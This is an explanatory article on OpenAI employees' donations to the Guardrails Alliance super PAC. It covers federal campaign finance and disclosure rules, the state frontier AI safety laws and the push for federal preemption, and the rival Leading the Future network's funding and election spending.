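# OpenAI employees' donations to the Guardrails Alliance super PAC

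## Background: super PACs, disclosure and the dispute over AI rules

In July 2026 the technology magazine Wired reported that seven employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one former employee had given money to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that supports stricter rules for AI companies. The largest gift, $200,000, came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. The founders of Guardrails Alliance set it up partly to counter Leading the Future, a far richer network that opposes rules it believes would stifle innovation. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, put the current employees' gifts at more than $215,000. By then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future.

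### Super PACs, ordinary PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Guardrails Alliance and Leading the Future's main committee are both super PACs. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections and reports its finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. An ordinary PAC can give money directly to candidates, but the law limits both what it receives and what it gives. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give such a PAC up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $3,500 if it has not yet qualified as a "multicandidate" committee. The FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* explains that an ordinary PAC belonging to a company or union may ask for money only from people associated with that sponsor. Ordinary PACs without a sponsor may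 ask anyone.

A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from people, companies, unions and other PACs, but it may not contribute to candidates. It makes independent expenditures, which pay for messages urging a vote for or against a candidate. Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary* defines these as excluding spending "in concert or cooperation with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate, a campaign or a party. A super PAC can therefore buy television ads praising a congressional candidate, but it cannot ask the campaign which message to run.

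Two court decisions in 2010 produced this arrangement. In Citizens United v. FEC, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit independent election spending by companies and unions, reasoning that spending made without a candidate's involvement does not corrupt the candidate. In SpeechNow.org v. FEC, a federal appeals court reasoned that contributions funding such spending cannot corrupt either, and it struck down limits on contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures, as USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* recounts. Critics have disputed the premise ever since, but it remains the law.

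The premise does not extend to money given directly to a candidate, which campaign professionals call hard money. For 2025–26, a person may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, up from $3,300 in the previous cycle. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person may give one candidate $7,000 in all (Inside Political Law, 2025). A donor with $200,000 could give the maximum to 28 candidates and still have $4,000 left, while a super PAC can accept the whole sum in a single payment.

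Hard money, the smaller checks that donors write directly to campaigns, may do more per dollar than donations to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that a campaign can spend hard money on staff, rallies or whatever message its managers think will work, while a super PAC must guess what the campaign needs and pays its own salaries first. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist interviewed for the article, adds that an outside group's blunder can hurt the candidate it meant to help. Broadcasters must also sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, a discount that super PACs do not get.

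Money can also reach politics through a 501(c)(4) group, a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. Such a group must operate primarily to promote social welfare. Under Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules, its main activity can be lobbying for legislation, and it can also campaign in elections as long as that is not its main activity. Some donors are attracted by the privacy, since the IRS generally does not require tax-exempt groups to disclose contributors' names to the public.

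A 501(c)(4) group may give money to a super PAC, which then lists the non-profit as its donor, not the people or companies that funded the non-profit. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* therefore cautions that the original source of a super PAC's money is not necessarily disclosed. In the AI dispute, one such non-profit is Public First Action, part of a separate network of pro-safeguard groups. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and that the AI company Anthropic chose to reveal its own $20 million gift. The same article quotes the network's co-founder Brad Carson as saying that OpenAI employees have given too, but no public record shows who they are or how much they gave. The OpenAI employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, are named in public filings.

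### How a donation becomes public

If an OpenAI engineer gives $5,000 to a super PAC on June 30, 2026, the contribution is dated by when the committee receives it. The FEC's *Recording nonconnected PAC receipts* defines that as the day a person acting for the committee takes possession of the money. A fundraiser who collects a check of this size has ten days to pass it to the treasurer, who has another ten days to deposit it. Once a donor's gifts to the committee exceed $200 in a calendar year, the committee must record the donor's full name, address, occupation and employer.

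Donors supply the name of their employer. Under the FEC's *Best efforts to document receipts*, a committee must ask for it when soliciting a donation and, if the donor leaves it out, ask again within 30 days. A committee that has asked properly has complied with the law even if the donor never answers. The procedure doesn't include checking with the employer, so some entries are wrong. Transformer found $17,500 of donations that listed OpenAI as the employer of someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

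The committee closes its books for the quarter on June 30 and must file its report by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on July 15. Each itemized gift appears in Schedule A of the report, which the FEC publishes in a searchable database that journalists use. Transformer's tracker, described in *About This Tracker*, collects new filings every six hours and sorts donors by the employer they named, grouping variant spellings under one company. A headline total for "OpenAI employees" is usually the sum of donations grouped this way. It leaves out donors below the $200 threshold and can miss anyone who wrote "self-employed" or left the employer field blank.

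Had the engineer waited one more day, the gift would have fallen into the next quarter. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* gives the dates for a PAC that files quarterly:

| Super PAC receives the gift | Report | Filing deadline |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 – June 30 | July quarterly | July 15, 2026 |
| July 1 – September 30 | October quarterly | October 15, 2026 |
| October 1 – October 14 | Pre-general | October 22, 2026 |
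| October 15 – November 23 | Post-general | December 3, 2026 |
| November 24 – December 31 | Year-end | January 31, 2027 |

A super PAC that files quarterly must disclose a gift received on June 30 within 15 days, but it can wait 106 days to disclose one received on July 1. A quarterly filer that spends money on a primary may also owe an extra report shortly before the vote. A PAC can instead choose to file monthly in an election year, and the FEC then requires it to report July's gifts by August 20. Voters may not learn who gave money late in the campaign until after the election. A super PAC that received a large gift on October 15, 2026 did not have to name the donor until December 3, a month after the November 3 election.

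Super PACs must report larger independent expenditures within a day or two, but they generally disclose their donors later. The public can therefore often see that a super PAC has bought $500,000 of advertising against a candidate well before learning who paid for it.

Guardrails Alliance launched on June 18, and its first report, due July 15, covered donations only through June 30. Wired published its story the day the report was due. Some of the OpenAI employees' gifts in the story appeared in that report. Others were known only from the donors or the committee and would appear in later quarterly filings, according to the copy of Wired's article on Fast Feed. A pledge appears in the FEC's records as a receipt only when the money arrives. The Brockmans had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future's broader effort, Fearn reports, and federal filings showed half of that.

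### Companies, contractors and their employees

Federal law bars companies from contributing to federal candidates, but most companies may give unlimited amounts to super PACs. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the donors barred from giving to super PACs: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

The ban on federal contractors' political contributions matters to AI companies because they sell to the government. Anthropic, for instance, won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors*. Under section 30119 of title 52 of the US Code, the ban begins when the agency requests proposals or when negotiations begin, whichever is earlier, and ends when the work is completed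 or negotiations end, whichever is later, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*. A company that bids and loses is therefore covered until negotiations end. The FEC clarified in a 2011 advisory opinion that super PACs may not take contractors' money, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the ban in Wagner v. FEC as a guard against companies paying politicians for contracts.

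The law on contractors' political donations is enforced less strictly than it is written. The Washington Examiner cites the Hamilton Company, a contractor that paid a $56,000 fine after giving a super PAC $300,000 in the 2020 cycle. A contractor could also give to a 501(c)(4) group that later funds a super PAC. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that earmarking such a gift for the super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC tends to ignore it.

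None of this stops a contractor's employees and stockholders from contributing from their personal assets, which federal regulations (11 CFR 115.6) allow and the FEC's *Employees of Federal Contractors* (2014) confirms. But in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), the lawyer Llewelyn Engel warns that reimbursement by the company, or even modest use of its resources, can turn a personal gift into an unlawful corporate one.

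Brockman and Cerón Uribe each gave personal money, so neither donation legally counts as OpenAI's, even though they differ in how much they gave and how much power they have over the company. OpenAI applies the same distinction to all its employees. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, a statement of June 1, 2026, the company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and had no employee-funded PAC, and that its staff were free to donate in a personal capacity.

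An employee who funds opponents of the company's president might worry about being fired. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so protection depends largely on state law. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, offers more protection than most states. Section 1101 of its Labor Code bars employers from making or enforcing any rule "forbidding or preventing employees from engaging or participating in politics," or any policy that controls or directs employees' political activities, or tends to (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1101*). Section 1102 adds that employers may not use the threat of dismissal to make employees follow, or refrain from following, any line of political action (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*).

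Neither section mentions donations. In a 1979 case, Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone, the California Supreme Court read political activity to include espousing a candidate or a cause, which clearly covers a gift to a super PAC. According to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*, an employer may still discipline someone whose political activity significantly disrupts the business or the person's own duties. A donation made from home would rarely do either. The law also doesn't address subtler consequences, such as a cooler relationship with a manager, which are harder to prove.

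### State laws and the push for preemption

Donors on both sides are spending to influence who writes the rules for the most powerful AI models. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the subject, and states have acted first. California's SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener led through the legislature, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which state assemblymember Alex Bores co-authored, takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

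The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only a few companies have reached. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must register with the state and publish a framework explaining how they manage severe risks. Every developer of a model above the threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on the model and notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Those notifications are exempt from the state's public records law.

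The law's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted by Bot Mutiny, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The model must have contributed materially to the incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law.

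SB 53 is similar. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress could override these state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the draft offered federal oversight, including audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from labor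 unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats within hours or days. A Senate draft in September proposed stricter terms. It would override state laws, but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Supporters of preemption argue that a company that releases a model online releases it in every state at once, and so must satisfy every state's rules. They say that complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would take time and money, and that the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. Leading the Future makes a version of this argument. Fortune (2025) reported that at its launch in August 2025 it promised to back AI-friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The group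 says it favors federal rules and rejects the charge that it wants none.

Defenders of state laws answer that preemption would remove existing rules in exchange for federal ones that might be weaker or never pass. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI." Defenders also see value in states legislating one after another. Transformer describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as de facto models for several other states, which suggests that legislatures have copied one another more often than they have passed conflicting rules.

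The complaint about a patchwork of state laws looks weaker for the three frontier statutes than for AI regulation as a whole, because the three closely resemble each other and their heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford compliance staff. The complaint is stronger against the many other state bills on AI in hiring, health care or consumer products, and the next state does not have to copy New York. The two camps are also closer on policy than their advertising suggests. According to the article on Rep. Lieu's site comparing Leading the Future with Public First Action, both accept some guardrails, including protections for children online.

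Only Congress can preempt state AI laws, so the money went into congressional races. The first large contest was Bores's run for a House seat in Manhattan. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard may follow. The new Congress convenes two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

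## Who at OpenAI gave, how much, and what the filings show

Four current OpenAI employees have been publicly named as donors to Guardrails Alliance. Besides Cerón Uribe, they are Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, who gave $5,000 each. The committee told Wired that at least three more current employees would appear in its later filings, according to Fearn's article in the business magazine Inc., published two days after Wired's July 15, 2026 story.

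HRKatha, a trade publication for personnel managers, gives the four donors' jobs in *OpenAI employees back rival AI policy group, highlighting differing views within workforce* (2026). In August, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reviewed federal filings covering January 2025 to June 2026 and found two OpenAI donors to Guardrails Alliance, who had given a total of $205,000.

| Donor | Job at OpenAI | Amount | Evidence |
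|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Research engineer | $200,000 | FEC filing to June 30; his own comments to Wired |
| Gabriel Wu | Safety researcher | $5,000 | FEC filing to June 30 |
| Julie Steele | Alignment researcher | $5,000 | Guardrails Alliance's word to Wired |
| Jason Wolfe | Alignment researcher | $5,000 | Guardrails Alliance's word to Wired |
| At least three other current employees | Not stated | Not stated | Guardrails Alliance's word to Wired |
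| One former employee | Not stated | Not stated | Wired's count |

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

### What the July filing confirmed

Guardrails Alliance reported $741,777.63 in receipts through June 30 in its July filing with the FEC. Cerón Uribe and Wu gave the $205,000 that Mission Local found in the FEC's data.

The evidence for Steele's and Wolfe's donations came from the committee instead, most likely because of timing. The law required the committee to report any $5,000 gift it had received by June 30, so their money probably arrived in the first two weeks of July, after the reporting period ended and before Wired published. Alternatively, their entries may not have listed an employer, or the committee may have counted pledges as gifts.

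The $215,000 total is fairly reliable, even though the July filing covers only $205,000 of it. Guardrails Alliance had an obvious interest in advertising support from inside OpenAI, but it gave Wired names and exact sums, which the donors could have disputed and which could be checked against the group's next report within about three months.

The four named donors gave exactly $215,000 in total, and Fearn puts the sum for all seven at "more than $215,000," so either the other three gave very little or Wired did not have their figures. If each of the three gave enough for the committee to itemize, together they gave at least $600 or so. If each had given $5,000, as Wu did, the staff total would be $230,000.

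The $215,000 covers only current staff, so it excludes the former employee's gift. Neither Fearn nor HRKatha names this donor or gives the amount. Searching the FEC's data for OpenAI would probably not find the gift either, since a former employee should list a new employer or none.

### Money that arrived after June 30

Any gifts to Guardrails Alliance from Steele, Wolfe or the three unnamed employees between July and September should appear in its October report. Any later gifts should appear in the reports filed around the election. Mission Local's search stopped at the end of June, so its count of two OpenAI donors does not cover the whole campaign.

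Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put Guardrails Alliance's cash at nearly $400,000 at the end of June. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 7 the committee announced $1.2 million of spending against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Unless it bought the advertising on credit, the committee needed at least $800,000 in new money after June 30, more than it had raised up to then.

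The announcement did not say who gave that money. OpenAI staff may have given some of it, and Curi credits the group with rallying tech workers, but this does not confirm any particular gift. If the committee did raise another $800,000, it has taken in more than $1.5 million, and the $205,000 that the two OpenAI donors gave by June would be at most 13% of that total. Any further gifts from their colleagues would raise OpenAI employees' share.

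### One large gift and several small ones

Cerón Uribe gave about 93% of the $215,000. If the three unnamed employees gave $5,000 each, his share would still be 87%. The average gift among the four named donors is $53,750, but the median is $5,000. "OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000" is accurate, but it could wrongly suggest that seven people gave about $30,000 each.

He provided 27% of the receipts that Guardrails Alliance, a new committee, reported through June 30, and he and Wu together provided about 28%. Without his gift, the committee would have reported about $542,000. It hoped to raise $15 million during the 2026 election cycle, and the staff gifts of $215,000 are 1.4% of that.

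Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, about 116 times the $215,000 that the seven employees are known to have given to Guardrails Alliance. Greg Brockman's half, $12.5 million, is about 58 times that total. Together, the couple gave more than 1,600 times as much as the three named donors other than Cerón Uribe combined.

News in the autumn did not change the comparison. The $25 million that Curi wrote Brockman had "pulled" out of Leading the Future was a second donation, which he had not yet made. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to make it. Three weeks later, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) still put the couple's donation to the group at $25 million. Mission Local's figure of $50 million for the Brockmans also includes their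 gifts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

Totals that sort donations by employer can mislead in the opposite direction, because Brockman is an OpenAI employee too. Transformer's *$12.60M in employee donations to federal candidates*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, listed him first among OpenAI donors as of June 4, with a single gift that made up more than 99% of the total. Someone who saw only the headline figure might conclude that OpenAI's workforce had given millions to political causes, when nearly all of the money came from its president and went to Leading the Future.

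### Cerón Uribe's reasons

Cerón Uribe told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He called the donation an "easy" decision because Guardrails Alliance was opposing Brockman and other technology billionaires who he believes want to keep AI unregulated.

Cerón Uribe worries that his research could be wasted because companies may not use the safety measures it produces. A researcher may develop a better test for dangerous behavior, but the employer can skip it to release a model sooner, and competitors need never adopt it. A legal requirement would apply to all of them. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 center on disclosure and leave most of the choice of safety methods to the companies, so they would not by themselves put his research into practice. Someone with his concern could still reasonably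 support such laws as a start, since regulators and the public can hold companies to their published plans.

His account of the other side is easier to dispute, because Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and has not asked for AI to go unregulated. It is fair to question whether the group's spending fits that stated support.

An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on Mission Local's data and referred the site to the company's existing statement on political activity, which says employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not responded publicly to the gifts by July 17, according to Fearn.

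### His other political gifts

Guardrails Alliance received less than half of Cerón Uribe's disclosed political money. Fearn, drawing on federal records that Transformer compiled, lists four other recipients:

| Recipient | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | Super PAC | $200,000 |
| Dream NYC | Super PAC supporting Alex Bores | $200,000 |
| Scott Wiener | House candidate, California | $14,000 |
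| Alex Bores | House candidate, New York | $7,000 |
| Manny Rutinel | House candidate, Colorado | $7,000 |
| **Total** | | **$428,000** |

The super PACs received $400,000 of this, or 93%, and the candidates' own campaigns received $28,000. Contribution limits account for much of the imbalance.

Bores was the main beneficiary. Dream NYC existed to support him, and Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000 on his behalf, according to Mission Local. Including the direct gift, Cerón Uribe gave $407,000 to Bores's campaign and to groups that spent in his favor. Some of that money may have gone to other races, since Guardrails Alliance later spent on those too. A super PAC pools its donations, so no one can trace one donor's dollars to a particular advertisement.

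His $200,000 gift to Dream NYC came late in the primary campaign. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the group had raised $402,510 by March 31, all but $10 of it from three other donors. Mission Local found his gift in filings that ran to June, so it arrived between April 1 and June 30. Dream NYC (2026) reported another $801,500 in receipts from April 1 to June 3. By Fearn's figures, the group spent about $2.48 million on Bores in all, so his gift could have covered roughly 8% of that.

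Cerón Uribe was also missing from Transformer's June 4 list of OpenAI donors, which suggests that his gifts to candidates became public after that date. Unless earlier filings listed him under another employer, he appears to have gone from no disclosed donations to more than $400,000 within a few months.

### The $14,000 for Scott Wiener

The gift to Wiener is twice the usual $7,000 limit on one person's donations to a House candidate. Fearn reports the sum without explaining it. No other OpenAI employee on Transformer's June list had given any candidate more than $7,000.

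Several things can put $14,000 beside one donor's name without anyone having broken the law:

- The data may count the same money twice. When a campaign assigns part of a payment to a different election, for instance, it files extra entries, and a program that adds up every line will overstate the gift.
- The donor may have given too much. A campaign that receives an excessive contribution generally has 60 days to put it right, for example by refunding the surplus.
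- Two people may have given the money. If a couple contributes from a joint account, the campaign can attribute half to each of them, provided both agree in writing.
- A special election for the same seat would have its own limits. A special primary and a special general election would add exactly $7,000, although neither Fearn nor Mission Local mentions one in Wiener's race.

A double count is the simplest of these explanations, because the figure is exactly twice the maximum. It is not certain, though, because Transformer's tracker correctly handled installment payments by his colleagues, including one who reached the $7,000 limit for Bores in five payments. Wiener's filings could settle it, since they list each payment's date, the election it was for and any refund.

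Cerón Uribe's disclosed giving falls from $428,000 to $421,000 if Wiener's campaign kept only $7,000 from him. The difference is small, but it means Fearn's figure of "at least $428,000" may be too high.

### What the donors do at OpenAI

All four named donors hold technical research jobs related to AI risks, and none is a senior executive. Steele and Wolfe work on alignment, and Wu works on safety. Cerón Uribe has worked on reducing AI's harms to society.

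The FEC's data alone would not show the pattern, because the donors' specialties come from press accounts. In Transformer's June list, Wu and Wolfe appear as "Researcher" and Steele as "Member Of Technical Staff," a title AI companies give to many kinds of engineers and scientists.

Fearn suggests that the donors' job titles may matter more than the size of their donations. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Inc. that the people building the technology can see its risks and capabilities best, and that they are worried. Safety researchers at OpenAI have access to tests and unreleased models that outsiders lack, which is a good reason to take their concerns seriously. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work, so the gifts are weaker evidence of concern among colleagues who build or sell products.

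Wu, Steele and Wolfe were political donors before Guardrails Alliance launched. By June 4, each had given the maximum $7,000 to Bores and another $7,000 to Wiener. With their gifts to Guardrails Alliance, each has given at least $19,000, for a combined total of at least $57,000. Fearn and HRKatha report only Cerón Uribe's reasons for choosing Guardrails Alliance, and the others may not share his view of Brockman.

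If the three unnamed employees also work on safety, the known support for Guardrails Alliance inside OpenAI comes from one professional group. A product manager or salesperson among them would suggest somewhat wider support.

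## Leading the Future: the super PAC the donors opposed

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from technology investors and executives. In its launch statement, the group described itself as the future "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry" (reprinted in Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). The founders wanted it to outlast a single election. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the group's website promised "enduring infrastructure" as well as short-term wins.

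Two political operatives, one from each party, run the group. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes their backgrounds. Zac Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and is a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the group. The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and the first three now have laws on frontier AI.

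### Four super PACs and a non-profit

Donors give mostly to the network's lead super PAC, which is also called Leading the Future. It passes money to two others that buy the advertising: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The lead super PAC had reported no independent expenditures of its own by June 4, 2026, according to Transformer's tracker. It had sent the two affiliates $5 million each on the same day in December 2025, and again in February. Each received another $10 million in the spring.

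Because the affiliates are separate, the same donors can pay for opposite partisan messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation by the group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. A Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA," while an American Mission ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior." Neither ad mentioned AI. Super PACs in the rival Public First network did much the same.

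A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers and began running ads only in mid-October 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the lead committee also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee.

Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, works under different rules. It runs issue campaigns, which can name candidates. According to the news site NOTUS, it has to report only its total fundraising to the IRS, once a year, as long as its ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat." The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto "run LTF which funds my crew."

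Public filings account for little of that funding. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists one donation to Build American AI, of $500,000 rather than the $5 million NOTUS reported. The two groups ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws. Apart from its transfers to the two affiliated super PACs, Leading the Future spent about $1.04 million that year, including on lawyers, consultants and polling. If the campaign cost what its organizers announced, around $9 million came from donors whom the public cannot identify. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

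### Payments, pledges and two different sums of $50 million

Most of the money came from one venture capital firm and one couple. The table combines Leading the Future's own filings with smaller gifts to its affiliates. Reports of those gifts come from NOTUS and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker.

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount |
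|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $25,000,000 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | February 11, 2026 | $25,000,000 |
| Ron Conway, investor | Think Big | October 21, 2025 | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | By December 31, 2025 | $250,000 |
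| Perplexity, AI search company | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$75,850,000** |

Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied 99% of this money. Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, twice what the company Perplexity gave to Leading the Future.

Some published totals are much higher, partly because the filings list the Andreessen Horowitz money twice. The committee listed each $25 million payment under the firm, which made it, and again with half under each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, because the law attributes a partnership's gift to its partners. Koltai's figure of $125 million appears to count this money twice, since it equals $50 million from the firm, $50 million from its founders and $25 million from the Brockmans.

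Leading the Future announced in January 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The lead committee's filing showed $50.3 million in receipts, including bank interest. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' combined cash at $49.6 million. By April the announced total had reached $140 million.

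Pledges probably explain much of the gap in fundraising, since Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million had not yet arrived in January, but they cannot explain the gap in cash. If the network did have $70 million in the bank, about $20 million of it was in accounts that do not appear in federal filings, most likely those of Build American AI.

The Brockmans' gifts are similarly easy to confuse, because two separate sums come to $50 million. The couple pledged $50 million to the network, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which found no history of political giving by them on anything like that scale. They paid $25 million in 2025, but Greg Brockman backed out of the second payment, while Andreessen Horowitz made its own in February 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* reported that the couple also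 gave $25 million to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc., so their 2025 payments to the two groups also totaled $50 million.

The filing lists OpenAI as Greg Brockman's employer, but Anna Brockman's entry has only a note that the committee had asked for the information. A search by employer therefore finds only half of the couple's gift, which is why Transformer's June total for OpenAI donors was only $12.6 million.

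### The case for one federal framework

Leading the Future argues that AI companies need a single national set of rules. At its launch, Moffatt and Vlasto warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow the technology down and "erect a patchwork of regulation." According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that the resulting delay would give China an advantage. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, said the wrong policies would put America's economic strength and national security at risk.

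The weakest step in this argument is the claim that state laws cause serious delay. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois center on disclosure, not approval. Requiring officials to approve each model could hold up a release, and TBPN Digest's *A16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman back $100M 'Leading the Future'* (2025) reported that the group would support candidates who opposed such an "AI FDA," named after the agency that approves medicines.

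The network denies that it opposes all regulation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in May, Vlasto said its candidates would work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI." All three Democrats it endorsed that day had called for AI regulation, for reasons including privacy, jobs and the environment. In April, Vlasto and Moffatt had said a framework should protect "the safety of users, families, and communities."

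NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The two descriptions are compatible, because one federal law could both place duties on developers and override state laws. The leaders' statements are vague about the important issue of how strict those duties would be.

In May, Build American AI backed an Illinois bill on AI safety but objected to its requirement for outside audits of frontier models. It said such audits "will be important, if implemented properly and professionally," but could become political or ineffective in agencies without enough AI expertise. Some people who want strict rules share the concern about expertise, but the audit requirement is one of the few provisions that would let outsiders check a company's claims about its own safety.

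### Rewarding allies and punishing opponents

The network copied its method from Fairshake, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving generously to actual or potential allies in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, who was skeptical of cryptocurrency. The news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office credits the strategy with results in Congress, where a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, became law.

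Spending against a few candidates can influence many others. A legislator who watches a colleague lose may decide to avoid the subject, and the super PAC then gets what it wants without spending anything in that legislator's race. The threat works only if politicians believe the group can defeat candidates.

Fairshake advertises its win rate for this reason, but a super PAC can easily inflate that figure by putting modest sums into races its candidates would have won anyway, which also rewards loyalty. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this "back the winners." In 2026 Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

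Leading the Future's affiliates followed the rewarding half of the model more closely than the punishing half. By early December, Citation Needed counted $37.6 million of independent expenditures in 50 races:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

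The Leading the Future network spent all of its money for opposing Democrats on an expensive campaign against Alex Bores, making an example of him. It spent the rest supporting its allies. It put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Critics object to the method, whichever candidates benefit. The watchdog group Public Citizen calls such committees "corporate supremacist" super PACs. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused Leading the Future of spending millions to "stop pro-safety candidates from ever reaching Congress." In April, advocacy organizations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing harm to children, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few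 companies.

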